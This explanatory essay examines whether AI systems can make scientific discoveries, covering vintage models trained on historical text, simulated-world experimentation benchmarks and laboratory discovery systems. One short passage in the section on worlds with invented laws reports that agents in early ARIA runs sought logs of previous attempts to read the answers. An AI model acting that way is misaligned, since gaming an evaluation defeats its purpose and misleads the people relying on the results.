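His claim about bodily experience is weaker. Newton's laws already imply what happens in the elevator. A released object keeps its speed while the floor accelerates, so the floor gains ½at² on it in time t, whatever the object weighs. A language model that can do school physics can work this out in words. Einstein had never ridden in such an elevator either, so imagining it gave him no new data. His contribution was to treat the match with gravity as a sign that gravity and acceleration were really the same.

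A simulator would not supply that decision, because it only computes the consequences of rules it already contains. It might make the match easier to notice, as imagining the scene evidently did for Einstein. But Einstein's recollections describe only how he reached the idea, so they can't rule out other routes. Zahavy reports no experiments on language models, so his conclusion that they are "structurally incapable" of the jump goes further than his evidence.

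### Evidence from disguised history

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small test of an easier skill, recognizing a new interpretation that someone else has supplied. The test gave an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters two rival explanations and asked which was the reinterpretation. One pair contrasted relativity with Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether, an invisible medium that supposedly carried light. Another contrasted quasicrystals, a new type of solid, with Linus Pauling's view that the samples were ordinary crystals grown together.

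With the original names, the model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced every name with a neutral label, it chose correctly in 48%, no better than guessing. The exception was relativity, where the model scored 100% with both the original names and the neutral labels, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognizable whatever the variables are called.

Remembering who turned out to be right can explain at most part of the model's drop in score when the names were removed. Two of the five cases were artificial, with no history to remember, and the score on those also fell, from 83% to 25%. The names presumably also told the model what the explanations were about, so removing them took away useful knowledge along with the answer. The test used one fairly small model, so it doesn't show what the strongest systems can do.

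Mathematics offers some evidence to the contrary. 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article based partly on reporting in *Nature*, that the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan regards an AI's refutation in May of an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős as a genuine conceptual advance. He says the system introduced some new, small-scale abstractions while solving the problem, but was still bringing together ideas from the mathematical literature, unlike Einstein's leap. Mullainathan is also familiar with AI's limits, since he worked on the experiment in which a network predicted orbits without finding Newton's law. If he is right, a model can invent concepts on a small scale, but how far this ability extends is an open question.

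### Removing the answer from the training text

Asking a current model to discover general relativity doesn't test whether it can form a new hypothesis, because it has read thousands of accounts of the theory. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training a model only on knowledge available before a 1911 cutoff, then seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. 张 reports that Hassabis sees this as a test of general AI.

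The cutoff year matters because in 1907 Einstein published his idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and in 1911 he used it to predict the bending of starlight. A model with a 1911 cutoff could have read about the step that Zahavy considers the jump. It would mainly have to find the right mathematics, which Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly do. Testing whether a model could make the jump itself would require a cutoff before 1907.

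In a more detailed proposal, the Einstein Test, an expert committee chooses a past breakthrough without telling the AI's developers which one. The AI receives the knowledge that existed before the breakthrough and the problem scientists faced at the time. The team running the test has to word the problem carefully, because mentioning the crucial evidence could give the answer away.

The system can also request experiments. Human assistants supply the results if scientists of the period had them or could have obtained them. To pass, the system must produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one or better than it.

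This tests more than reading, because a system that requests the right measurement and receives it has gained information through interaction, even if its assistants looked the result up. Hassabis's version, as reported, tests only what a model can do with the text it was trained on.

### Models that stop in 1900, 1913 and 1930

Models trained only on old text are often called vintage or historical language models. Several groups have trained them, but none has yet run either test in full.

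Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built GPT-1900, the smallest of the three models discussed here, for a project called Machina Mirabilis. He gave it descriptions of some physical effects that scientists could already observe at the time, along with Einstein's elevator thought experiment. 张 reports that the model mostly failed, producing physics that sounded plausible but did not seem to reflect an understanding of how the phenomena were related.

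Its best-known answer concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model suggested that light breaks up into a large number of separate pulses. This resembles Einstein's proposal of 1905 that light comes in packets, now called photons. But Einstein also said how much energy each packet carries. If ν is the light's frequency, h is Planck's constant and W is the energy needed to leave the metal, an electron can escape with at most

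K = hν − W.

Brighter light of the same color should therefore release more electrons but not faster ones, and experimenters can check this. The idea that light comes in separate pulses doesn't imply this formula. That idea also wasn't entirely new, since Newton had described light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier, and books from before 1900 discuss his theory.

Training on old books was only the first stage for some versions of the model. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* lists three more: extra physics texts, practice at answering questions, and reinforcement learning. In the last stage, the model was given evidence such as the photoelectric effect or radioactive decay and was rewarded for reasoning about why the physics it had learned couldn't explain it. This version's score on a physics evaluation peaked at 0.58 during training.

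That score can't show how much the model worked out from the old books. The later training directed it to the observations that mattered and taught it to expect the old physics to fail. Physicists in 1900 had to decide for themselves whether a puzzling result called for a new theory or a more careful measurement.

*GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* reports that the standard base model's training data includes some text from after 1900, and introduces a separate version built on a cleaner base model. Hla also trained *GPT-1905* on about 40 billion tokens. Its training text covers Max Planck's early work but not special relativity or the photon, so it is better suited to tests involving Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

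*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model, talkie-1930, trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. General relativity was well established by then, so Hassabis's test can't be run on this model. The developers suggest testing it on later inventions instead, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, but have not reported any results.

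They did test whether it could learn to program, although its training text predates digital computers. They showed it a few short Python programs and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. It did far worse than a similar model trained on web text, and its correct answers were all single lines or small changes to the examples. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This is a small step, but the model must have recognized that decoding reverses encoding.

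Its predictions about the future were less impressive. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it predicted that steamships would take ten days to get from London to New York in 2026, and that a second world war was unlikely.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose training text stops just before the First World War. Using modern examples when teaching a model to answer questions can bring in modern ideas, so TypewriterLM's developers required the example answers to use only words from a passage written before the cutoff, plus a short list of common words such as "the". Talkie's developers instead used Claude models to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this gave it some modern habits.

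### Measuring what leaked through

Knowledge from after a model's cutoff can get into its training text through a new introduction to an old book or a wrong date in a library catalog. Luo and colleagues tested for this with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They first measured the probability each model assigned to a description of each event, which should be higher if the training text covered the event. As expected, the descriptions became less probable around each model's cutoff, while for a modern model their probability stayed fairly flat over time.

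They then asked the models about 1,744 of the events. Another language model checked whether each answer contained something true that was not in the question.

| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled | Science questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM (1913) | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
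| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% | 35.6% |

"Earlier" and "later" refer to each model's cutoff. The event scores are for versions trained to answer questions, and the science scores are for the base models.

The low rates for later events are only weak evidence that little had leaked. GPT-1900 gave correct information about only 13.5% of the events its training text should have covered, so it might also fail to mention most of what had leaked. The list of events can miss leaks too. When the checker also required the right year, talkie's rate for later events was 0.0%, yet Levine and colleagues report that it could give some correct details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

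Luo's team traced some of TypewriterLM's leaks to serial publications, which library records may list under the year the series began. A report on American mineral resources that mentioned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 passed the filter because its series had started in 1882. An early version of the model also contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a congressional journal that began in 1789.

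Scientific journals can run for centuries too. A single misdated volume could contain the theory that a model is supposed to discover, and checking against a list of wars and treaties would be unlikely to reveal the error.

### Why neither failure nor success settles much yet

The last column of the table gives scores on difficult grade-school science questions. Most have four possible answers, so guessing would get about 25% right. GPT-1900 scored below that, and TypewriterLM only slightly above it. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters than TypewriterLM, scored 51.6%. Some of the gap may come from the modern wording of the questions, but a model that has trouble with school science was unlikely to discover relativity, so its failure is very weak evidence about whether a stronger model could.

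The text is also scarce and often damaged. Even talkie's 260 billion tokens are about a hundredth of what the largest modern models train on. Everything had to come from printed pages, and Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple corrections raised this to about 70%.

A model can't resolve a conflict between theories that barely appear in its training text. All three models learned mainly from English, whereas Einstein and Planck published their main papers in German. Royal Society papers made up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, although its library books included other scientific works.

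In April, the team behind talkie was training a model about as capable as GPT-3, which it hoped to release that summer. The team estimated that it could eventually collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be much weaker than the systems that now produce new mathematics.

Success would also be hard to interpret, because the model might have read the answer in a misdated document or been given much of it in the prompt. Suppose physicists in 1900 knew of 1,000 unexplained results, each equally likely to lead to a new theory. A prompt that named the right one would give the model about ten bits of information. Describing Einstein's elevator thought experiment would give it even more, because Einstein had to think of the experiment himself.

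A fairer test would mix the decisive observations with others that led to no discovery. In 1903, for example, the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which other scientists soon found did not exist. A model that proposed a revolutionary theory for N-rays as readily as for the photoelectric effect would show little judgment.

The Einstein Test also has a proposed forward-looking version, in which a system receives everything people know today and has to produce a new breakthrough. Its training text can't contain the answer if nobody has found it yet. But the answer can't be compared with a historical theory either, so for most questions about nature, somebody would have to test it by experiment.

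## How well language models experiment in simulated worlds

A model trained on text has read about many experiments without performing any. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that, in simple settings, a learner could pick up a strategy for experimenting from records of someone else's experiments, then use it on causal systems it had never encountered.

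### Learning to experiment from records

Records of old experiments can't tell a learner how a new system works, but they can show it how to find out. Suppose an expert always sets each variable in turn, watches what happens to the others, and then uses the results to reach a goal:

do(X₁), do(X₂), …, do(Xₙ), then the action that best achieves the goal.

The first part is the same for every system, so it is easy to imitate. Carrying it out gives the learner all the information it needs to choose the last action. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the learner makes its own interventions on the new system.

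Lampinen and colleagues tested the idea on systems with five variables, A to E. Each round used a new causal diagram. The learner had five steps to set variables and observe the results, then had to make one particular variable as large as possible. It trained by predicting an expert's next action in recorded rounds, much as a language model trains by predicting the next word.

In every recorded round, D had no effect on E, either directly or through other variables. In the hardest test rounds, however, setting D was the best way to raise E. A learner that had memorized which variables usually matter would have ignored D, but this learner achieved nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices were also closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value so far.

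In a second version, only five of ten variables mattered in each round, and a cue marked which ones. The learner experimented once on each marked variable and did not experiment on the others, even when it had never seen that marked set in training.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained on text. It could apply such strategies to new cases when its prompt contained a few example experiments with explanations and reasoning.

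Learning was easier in the five-variable study than it would be from journals. The expert the model learned from behaved almost perfectly, and the supply of new records never ran out. The model also knew what all the variables were, needed only one experiment on each, and never had to guess that an unmeasured factor was involved. The study therefore shows that a model trained on text can learn to experiment, but it doesn't show how well today's models do it.

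### Settling for an early success

The clinic choosing between a standard treatment and a new one faces a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Researchers had given such problems to language models before 2026. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) say in *Failing to Explore* that these earlier tests were mostly designed to measure other abilities, such as learning from a conversation, and offered no way to control how much exploring a problem required. They built three tasks in which the amount of exploring required can be controlled.

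In the first task, the model searches for the highest point on a hidden curve, and each query reveals the height at one place. The curve has many moderate hills and one very high but narrow peak. In the second, the model explores a tree of rewards one step at a time. Some branches start with high rewards that hardly improve, while others start with low rewards that rise steadily.

In the third task, the model sets a list of variables to true or false and learns only how many hidden conditions it has satisfied. One condition counts many times toward that total, but its variables appear in no other condition, so progress on the others doesn't help the model set them correctly. If that condition involves five variables, a random setting satisfies it one time in 32.

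The researchers compared the models with rules that take a few lines of code. On the hidden curve, for instance, the rule spends 80% of its queries on points spread across the whole range and the rest near the best point found. These are the results for GPT-5, where 1 is the highest possible reward:

| Task | GPT-5, 36 queries | Simple rule, 36 queries | GPT-5, 48 queries | Simple rule, 48 queries |
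|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden curve | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Tree of rewards | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Hidden conditions | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

GPT-5's score on the curve fell when it had more queries, which suggests that its results varied between runs and that it made little use of the extra queries. Larger models weren't always better. On the tree, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 0.91 with 48 queries.

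When another small model's search failed, it had often found a moderate hill early and spent most of its remaining queries nearby. On the tree, it tended to follow whichever branch it entered to the end.

Splitting the queries among several independent searches and keeping the best result improved the models' scores. JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that on these tasks splitting can't beat the best possible single search, so the models' single searches must have fallen well short of it. Periodically replacing the history of queries with a summary also helped.

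In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) at ARIA, a British government research funding agency, found "surprisingly little automatic benefit" from letting newer models write code for their own search programs. The models had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material, using noisy measurements, and each experiment after the first 15 lowered their score.

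This seems to be because models used it differently. GPT-5.4 usually wrote short scripts to test variations on its best mixture, and ran about 35 experiments on average. Gemini 3.1 wrote ambitious optimization programs and ran about 159. It found better materials on average, but the extra experiments counted against it and its programs often ran out of time. A model that can write a good search program still has to judge how much searching is worthwhile.

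### Training on interventions

Developers might be able to train that judgment. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to choose interventions on systems whose causal diagram it already had. The aim was to learn the exact form of each effect, for example whether doubling a cause doubles or quadruples its effect.

At each step, the language model proposes four interventions, such as setting X₂ to 1.3. The method tries all four on the simulated system and checks how much each result would improve a copy of the program that is learning the effects. It then carries out the best one and trains the language model to prefer it to the worst one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards shrink as there is less left to learn, and comparing proposals avoids this problem. The gain from an intervention fell about 500-fold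 during training, but the ranking of the proposals stayed much the same.

On a system with five variables, the trained model's median prediction error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for choosing interventions by expected information gain and 2.21 for choosing them at random. Only one variable had more than one cause, and the model aimed 99.8% of its interventions at that variable's two causes. Nobody had told it to do this. The plan is sensible because learning how two causes combine requires many different settings of both.

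The results were less steady with 30 variables. The lowest error during training averaged 1.95, compared with 5.80 for random choice, but the error at the end averaged 4.13 and varied greatly among the three runs.

The comparison also undercounts the method's experiments. Cooper and Velasquez count one intervention per step, but the method obtained results for all four proposals before picking one, and in a laboratory each of those trials would be an experiment. The extra trials don't explain the whole improvement, because random proposals that received the same trials had an average error of 2.10, compared with 0.92 for the trained model. But random proposals also lack whatever the language model had already learned about experiments from text, so the test can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of training.

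Training on interventions therefore seems to help a model choose them. However, the evidence covers only systems with a known causal diagram, and the method tunes the model to the system under study. The evidence doesn't show whether such training makes a model better at experimenting in general.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a test made up of games in which the player isn't told the goal. François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, created the earlier ARC puzzles, which gave a few examples of a pattern and asked the solver to continue it. The new games take place on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. A player can press up to five keys, select a cell or undo a move, but isn't told what these actions do.

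The player has to explore to find out how the controls work, which objects matter, how they affect one another, and what ends a level. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so knowledge from reading gives little direct help. They also checked that a million random moves would not beat any level after the first.

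The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. Thinking and running calculations don't count as actions, but trying every key in every position lowers the score. People can solve all the games, but in March 2026 leading models scored below 1%.

Scores rose quickly after that. The ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

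The two Astra figures come from different *harnesses*, the programs that show the model each position, pass on its moves and control what it can see of its past play. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed for managing a long history.

The model was the same, so the gap suggests that Astra lost many points because it kept poor track of what it had already discovered. This fits the finding that summaries helped models explore. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models.

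Some of the improvement may also come from practice on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers can have a model generate new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its earlier puzzles. During one test, Gemini 3 used ARC's mapping from numbers to colors correctly, although the prompt didn't mention it. The official score for the new test comes from private games, which makes memorizing solutions harder but doesn't rule out practice on similar games.

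### Worlds with invented laws

A player can win a game without stating its rules. Rowstron and Chadha built a more direct test of whether a model can state the rules, using a research agent called Albert. Albert works in five virtual worlds, modeled loosely on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause-and-effect problems. Each world has about five laws, which differ from Earth's, so a model that relies on textbook knowledge will often be wrong.

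Albert gives copies of one language model different roles. An Explorer makes the first measurements. A Theorist then suggests several hypotheses with an experiment for each, a Director picks which to test, and a Technician carries out the experiment. When the record gets too long, a Chronicler condenses it. All but the Explorer repeat their steps as needed, for up to 24 hours, until the Director submits a theory.

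| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | All five laws | Two laws |
| Cause and effect | All but one | All |
| Ecology, physics, genetics | At most three of five in each | At most three of five in each |

The last three worlds include some laws that no model found. Even so, GPT-5.5's result in chemistry is good evidence that a language model can work out unfamiliar laws from its own experiments. ARIA has kept the details of the worlds secret so that they don't end up in training data.

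However, each model had three attempts at each world, and only the best one counted. Like pass@k, this scoring makes an unreliable model look better than it would in a single attempt.

The scoring doesn't penalize false laws, but it gives no credit for partly correct ones. A theory with three correct laws and two invented ones scores the same as a theory with only the three correct ones, although a scientist who relied on the first would be worse off. Language models graded the theories, and people checked many of the results.

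In early runs, some agents unexpectedly looked for the logs of previous attempts and tried to read the answers there. ARIA had to isolate the runs to make sure that the agents found answers by experimenting.

### Building a model from scratch

A hypothesis is easier to find when someone has already listed the quantities it should contain. Two earlier tests provided such a list. BoxingGym uses ten models from the scientific literature and allows up to ten experiments. NewtonBench uses 108 altered versions of 12 physical laws and allows up to 200 experiments.

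*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) leaves more to the agent. Before anyone fits any numbers, the agent has to decide on the *model structure*, which means the quantities a hypothesis contains and how they act on one another. The problem comes with no list of candidate equations, so the agent has to choose this structure by abduction.

A program generates each simulated system, or world, from a secret starting number. One investigation then goes as follows:

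1. The agent reads a short description of the setting, the recorded signals, the available experiments and their prices. The description doesn't say how many hidden quantities there are, and some of the signals may be useless.
2. The agent buys experiments until it chooses to stop or runs out of budget. It can start the system in a different state, disturb it, hold one quantity fixed, or run it for longer than usual.
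3. The agent writes a set of equations with unknown coefficients.
4. A separate program finds the coefficients that best fit the purchased data. It reports them along with the remaining error, called the *training error*. The agent can then revise its equations or buy more data.
5. The agent submits its final equations, and the researchers test them on experiments it never saw.

The hidden tests include unusual starting conditions, new interventions and much longer runs. For systems without randomness, an agent passes if its average error stays below a tenth of the system's variation, even on the hardest group of tests. For example, if a population has a spread of 20 animals, the predictions must be off by less than about two animals on average.

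Nine language models each investigated 80 worlds. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven each solved between 17 and 24. The researchers also ran nine conventional methods for finding equations and counted a world as solved if any of them succeeded.

| Kind of world | Number | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Other seven models | Conventional methods, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
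| Quantities that change over time | 36 | 18 | 10 | 3–8 | 3 |
| Quantities that also vary in space | 12 | 12 | 12 | 7–12 | 1 |
| Fixed relationships and causal systems | 16 | 9 | 9 | 0–7 | 10 |
| Systems with random behavior | 16 | 9 | 7 | 1–5 | Not tested |

The conventional methods couldn't choose their own experiments, but they received up to three sets of data for each world, including data from the experiments Astra ran. Their good results on fixed relationships show that a language model adds little when the task is mostly fitting a curve. The language model has an advantage when the equations have to explain how something changes over time.

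These equations use a fixed vocabulary of familiar functions, such as powers, exponentials and curves that level off. Agents write their hypotheses in the same vocabulary, so they can always express a correct answer. To succeed, they must use new measurements to recombine known parts, but they don't have to invent a new kind of quantity.

### Two populations and two hidden food stores

One of the ecology worlds contains two populations, whose sizes the agent can measure, and two stores of food, which it can't observe in an ordinary run. An outside source refills both stores. Each population lives on its own store but also depletes the other's, so the populations compete even though neither affects the other directly.

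The agent's instructions mention two population signals, a feed that it can adjust, and the possibility that "resource conditions may affect the dynamics", but not how many resources there are. If the agent suddenly adds animals to one population, the other's response can help show whether the two compete directly or through a shared supply. A long run can reveal a store that is slowly emptying.

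Astra had 243 units to use. It used 2 on one standard run, 15 on five runs with chosen starting populations, and 20 on two runs with a different feed rate. It then used 12 on two sudden additions, 32 on four runs with one population held fixed, and 56 on four longer or more extreme runs. The largest amount, 105 units, went to seven direct readings of the hidden stores, and one unit was left over.

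The direct readings established that there were exactly two stores, because asking for a third returns nothing. Astra compared models with one and two stores as it collected data, and had the separate program fit equations 32 times. In its final version, the first store changes at the rate

Au − (h + vx₁ + px₂)r,

where r is the amount in the store, u is the feed rate, and x₁ and x₂ are the two populations. The other letters are fitted coefficients. The feed adds food, some is lost anyway, and both populations use up the rest.

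This isn't quite right, because only one population depletes each store in the true system. Astra still passed, with an error of 0.091 against a limit of 0.1.

Many other successful answers were also wrong in some detail. Of the 230 submissions that passed across all worlds and models, only six contained the same terms as the true equations, and 53 differed from the true equations in which quantities affect which. Some of the differences are harmless, because two formulas can describe the same behavior. But as in the orbit experiments, an answer can predict well without describing the true mechanism.

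DeepSeek v4.1 Flash had more trouble in another ecology world, where one of the three signals was useless because it was just a delayed copy of the second population. DeepSeek added two hidden quantities to its equations to reproduce this copy, but none to represent food.

It then revised its equations for the second population, b. The first version included a term that stopped b from growing too large. The revision replaced that term and fitted the eight purchased runs much better, with a training error 76% lower. At the lowest feed rate, the new equation was

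rate of change of b = −0.427b + 0.441b².

When b is 0.9, this is about −0.03, so the population shrinks. When b is 1.1, it is about +0.06, and the population grows faster and faster without limit. The switch from shrinking to growing happens at 0.97, and none of DeepSeek's runs at that feed rate went above this value, so the fit looked excellent. One hidden test, at a higher feed rate, started both populations near 7.3. The revised model predicted runaway growth there, and its error over the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126.

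Another run with a large starting population might have exposed the problem. In the ecology world that Astra solved, the agent's budget allowed starting populations as high as 2.5, well above 0.97.

### Which step fails

An agent can fail because it collected the wrong data or because it wrote the wrong equations. To distinguish these causes, Ji and colleagues fitted the true equations, with unknown coefficients, to the data from each of the 490 failed investigations. In 268 cases (55%), the fitted equations passed the hidden tests even when the fitting program started from random coefficients. In another 37%, they passed only when it started from the true coefficients. In the remaining 9%, the data was inadequate.

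The researchers also swapped data and equations between agents. In worlds that Astra had solved, its equations passed in 193 of 210 cases when fitted to a failing agent's data. The failing agents' equations passed in only 11 of 197 cases when fitted to Astra's data. DeepSeek and Kimi K3 spent 90% of their budgets on average, almost as much as Astra, but solved far fewer worlds.

These results strongly suggest that the equations were the main factor, though they probably understate the importance of choosing experiments. The researchers set each budget at two and a half to four times what a sufficient set of experiments required, so an agent could waste much of it and still have enough. The search tasks where GPT-5 lost to simple rules left less room for waste and depended almost entirely on choosing well.

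Data can be good enough to fit the right equations without revealing that other equations are wrong. In worlds without randomness, about half of the failing models that could be run closely matched the data their agents had collected but failed elsewhere. These agents needed an experiment whose result their current hypothesis would predict incorrectly, but they either didn't run one or didn't learn from it.

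Four of the models repeated 18 worlds with all the normally hidden quantities visible and still failed in 55 of 72 investigations, so finding those quantities wasn't the main obstacle. In a network of 12 parts, Astra and DeepSeek both correctly identified all 16 connections. DeepSeek assumed that each effect was proportional to the difference between two parts and had an error of 0.97, while Astra let the effects level off and had an error of 0.094.

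Agents often made their models worse by revising them. They submitted more than one model in 510 investigations, and in 235 of these the last predicted less accurately than an earlier one. The researchers looked more closely at 48 such cases in which the agent had fitted both models to the same data. In 35 of them, the later model had the lower training error, so the agent had reduced the error it was targeting but made its predictions worse. But agents discarded a winning answer this way in only seven of the 720 investigations, so avoiding this mistake would have prevented few of the failures.

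At least in these worlds, agents therefore fail most often at writing down how the quantities affect one another. A further experiment supports this, because agents did better when they already knew part of the right structure. The researchers gave some agents the correct equations for one world, or let them keep correct equations they had found themselves, and then had them investigate a second world that shared a mechanism with the first. These agents solved the second world in 15 of 42 investigations, compared with five of 64 for agents without correct equations. When the second world lacked the shared mechanism, the equations made no clear difference.

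## Discovery systems that run real experiments

A laboratory measurement can reveal something that nobody knew, whereas an agent in a simulated world is trying to find laws that people have already written.

Machines began choosing their own experiments well before modern language models existed. According to Ross King's survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a robot called Adam was the first to discover something new this way. Adam studied yeast genes. It stored background knowledge and competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, and revised the probability of each. A later robot, Eve, tested possible drugs and used each set of results to choose which to test next. King worked on both robots.

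Newer systems use language models to read papers, propose hypotheses and write instructions for equipment. They can work on many more subjects than Adam could, but it is harder to tell where their results come from. A result may come partly from the literature, partly from the experiment, and partly from scientists who set the goal, selected a proposal or corrected a mistake.

### Old drugs for new uses

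On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two systems that propose hypotheses from the literature and leave the laboratory work to people.

Google's Co-Scientist runs an "idea tournament" in which agents generate hypotheses, debate them and score them for novelty and feasibility (Tech Times, *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks*, 2026). Google DeepMind (2026) says that discovery relies on connecting disparate facts. Swanson connected facts about fish oil and Raynaud's disease in much the same way.

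Researchers at Stanford used Co-Scientist to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. It helped them identify vorinostat, a cancer drug that US regulators had already approved. They tested the drug on organoids, small clumps of liver cells that behave somewhat like the organ. TGFβ, a signaling protein that promotes scarring, changes how these cells package their DNA, and vorinostat reduced those changes by 91%.

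The drug and the reason to try it came from the literature, and the experiment added the 91% figure. That figure was measured in cells outside the body and covers one step in the process that leads to scarring, so it doesn't show that vorinostat would help a patient. Co-Scientist's proposals for acute myeloid leukemia reached a similar stage. Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* reports that some of the proposed drugs selectively killed leukemia cells in the laboratory at clinically relevant concentrations.

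Robin, from the research organization FutureHouse, also analyzes the results of the experiments it suggests. It used two language models from 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2026). Robin studied dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. One layer of cells in the eye normally swallows debris, and Robin looked for drugs that might make these cells swallow more. Laboratory tests supported ripasudil, a drug doctors already use for other purposes.

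Robin then suggested measuring how the drug changed gene activity in the cells. The measurements showed increased activity in the gene ABCA1, which may help explain the drug's effect and could be a target for other drugs. Scientists did the laboratory work, but Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* reports that the system produced all the hypotheses, analyses and figures in the paper's main text. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts working from the same raw data confirmed Robin's conclusions.

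FutureHouse's researchers said that, to their knowledge, nobody else had proposed treating dry macular degeneration with ROCK inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes ripasudil. Some people replied online that the idea was obvious in retrospect. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that the researchers accepted the idea was not yet a "move 37", a reference to a famously surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo.

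FutureHouse (2025) claims more novelty for a second drug, KL001, which acts on cells' internal clocks. Nobody had used it in humans, and FutureHouse knew of no earlier proposal that a drug could help these cells clear debris in this way. Both drugs have passed tests only on cells in a dish, so nobody knows yet whether either would protect a patient's sight.

### What the model was told

In Co-Scientist's third case, researchers at Imperial College London had found a new way that bacteria transfer genes, which may help explain how antibiotic resistance spreads. They had confirmed the mechanism by experiment but not published it when Co-Scientist proposed the same one, according to SAPO 24's *Google cria co-cientista de IA que colabora com cientistas biomédicos*, which relays Google's account.

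The match was evidence about Co-Scientist, but nobody learned anything new about bacteria from it. The strength of that evidence depends on what information the system had. The result was unpublished, but earlier papers may have contained most of its parts. The wording of the question may also have given away some of the answer, as it could in the Einstein Test.

A public dispute in September 2026 raised the same problem. Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as the *New York Times* reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

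Claude may have reached the same result independently, or its answer may have drawn on the group's findings, in which case it repeated a discovery that people had already made. The enzymes behave the same way in either case, so no laboratory experiment can settle who deserves the credit. Settling it requires a record of everything the model received, including its prompts, uploaded files, search results and training data. Answering Buckmaster's question about his drafts and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof required the same kind of record.

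If the disputed information was in a prompt or a file, researchers can also rerun the model without it. Suppose a model proposes a particular enzyme in 60 of 100 runs with a group's notes, but in none of 100 runs without them. The notes then supplied something essential. If the model still proposes the enzyme in 55 of 100 runs without the notes, it could probably have reached the idea from its other sources. The test is much harder if the notes were in the training data, because someone would have to train another model without them.

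Credit is easier to assign when a system's sources are visible. Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University, asked GPT-6.2 Astra who had drawn an anonymous album of Canadian scenes from 1808. In 22 minutes it suggested a French aristocrat, the Viscount de Chabot, based partly on a footnote in a 2014 dissertation. Inc. Russia reports that Humphries then requested the archival documents himself and found a diary entry in which de Chabot described making one of the drawings. The model found the candidate in existing writing, and Humphries confirmed it with the diary, which specialists in Canadian history hardly knew.

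### A robot laboratory for yeast

*Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. King is the senior author of the study on the system. Robots do much of the physical work, and the system uses a language model only after other programs have searched for promising hypotheses.

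The researchers began with about 60,000 recorded relationships in the biology of brewer's yeast. They used inductive logic programming to find general patterns in these relationships and express them as rules that people can read and check. This produced 735 small programs made of such rules. The researchers combined the programs with measurements of the chemicals in yeast cells and obtained 1,933 candidate hypotheses about 16 amino acids.

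They chose to test hypotheses about five of the amino acids. The language model designed experiments that the equipment could carry out and translated them into instructions for the robots. The robots grew yeast with extra amino acids and various harmful chemicals, and measured its growth.

Several predictions failed. For example, arginine did not protect yeast from lithium. But arginine and caffeine together slowed the yeast's growth more than their separate effects would suggest.

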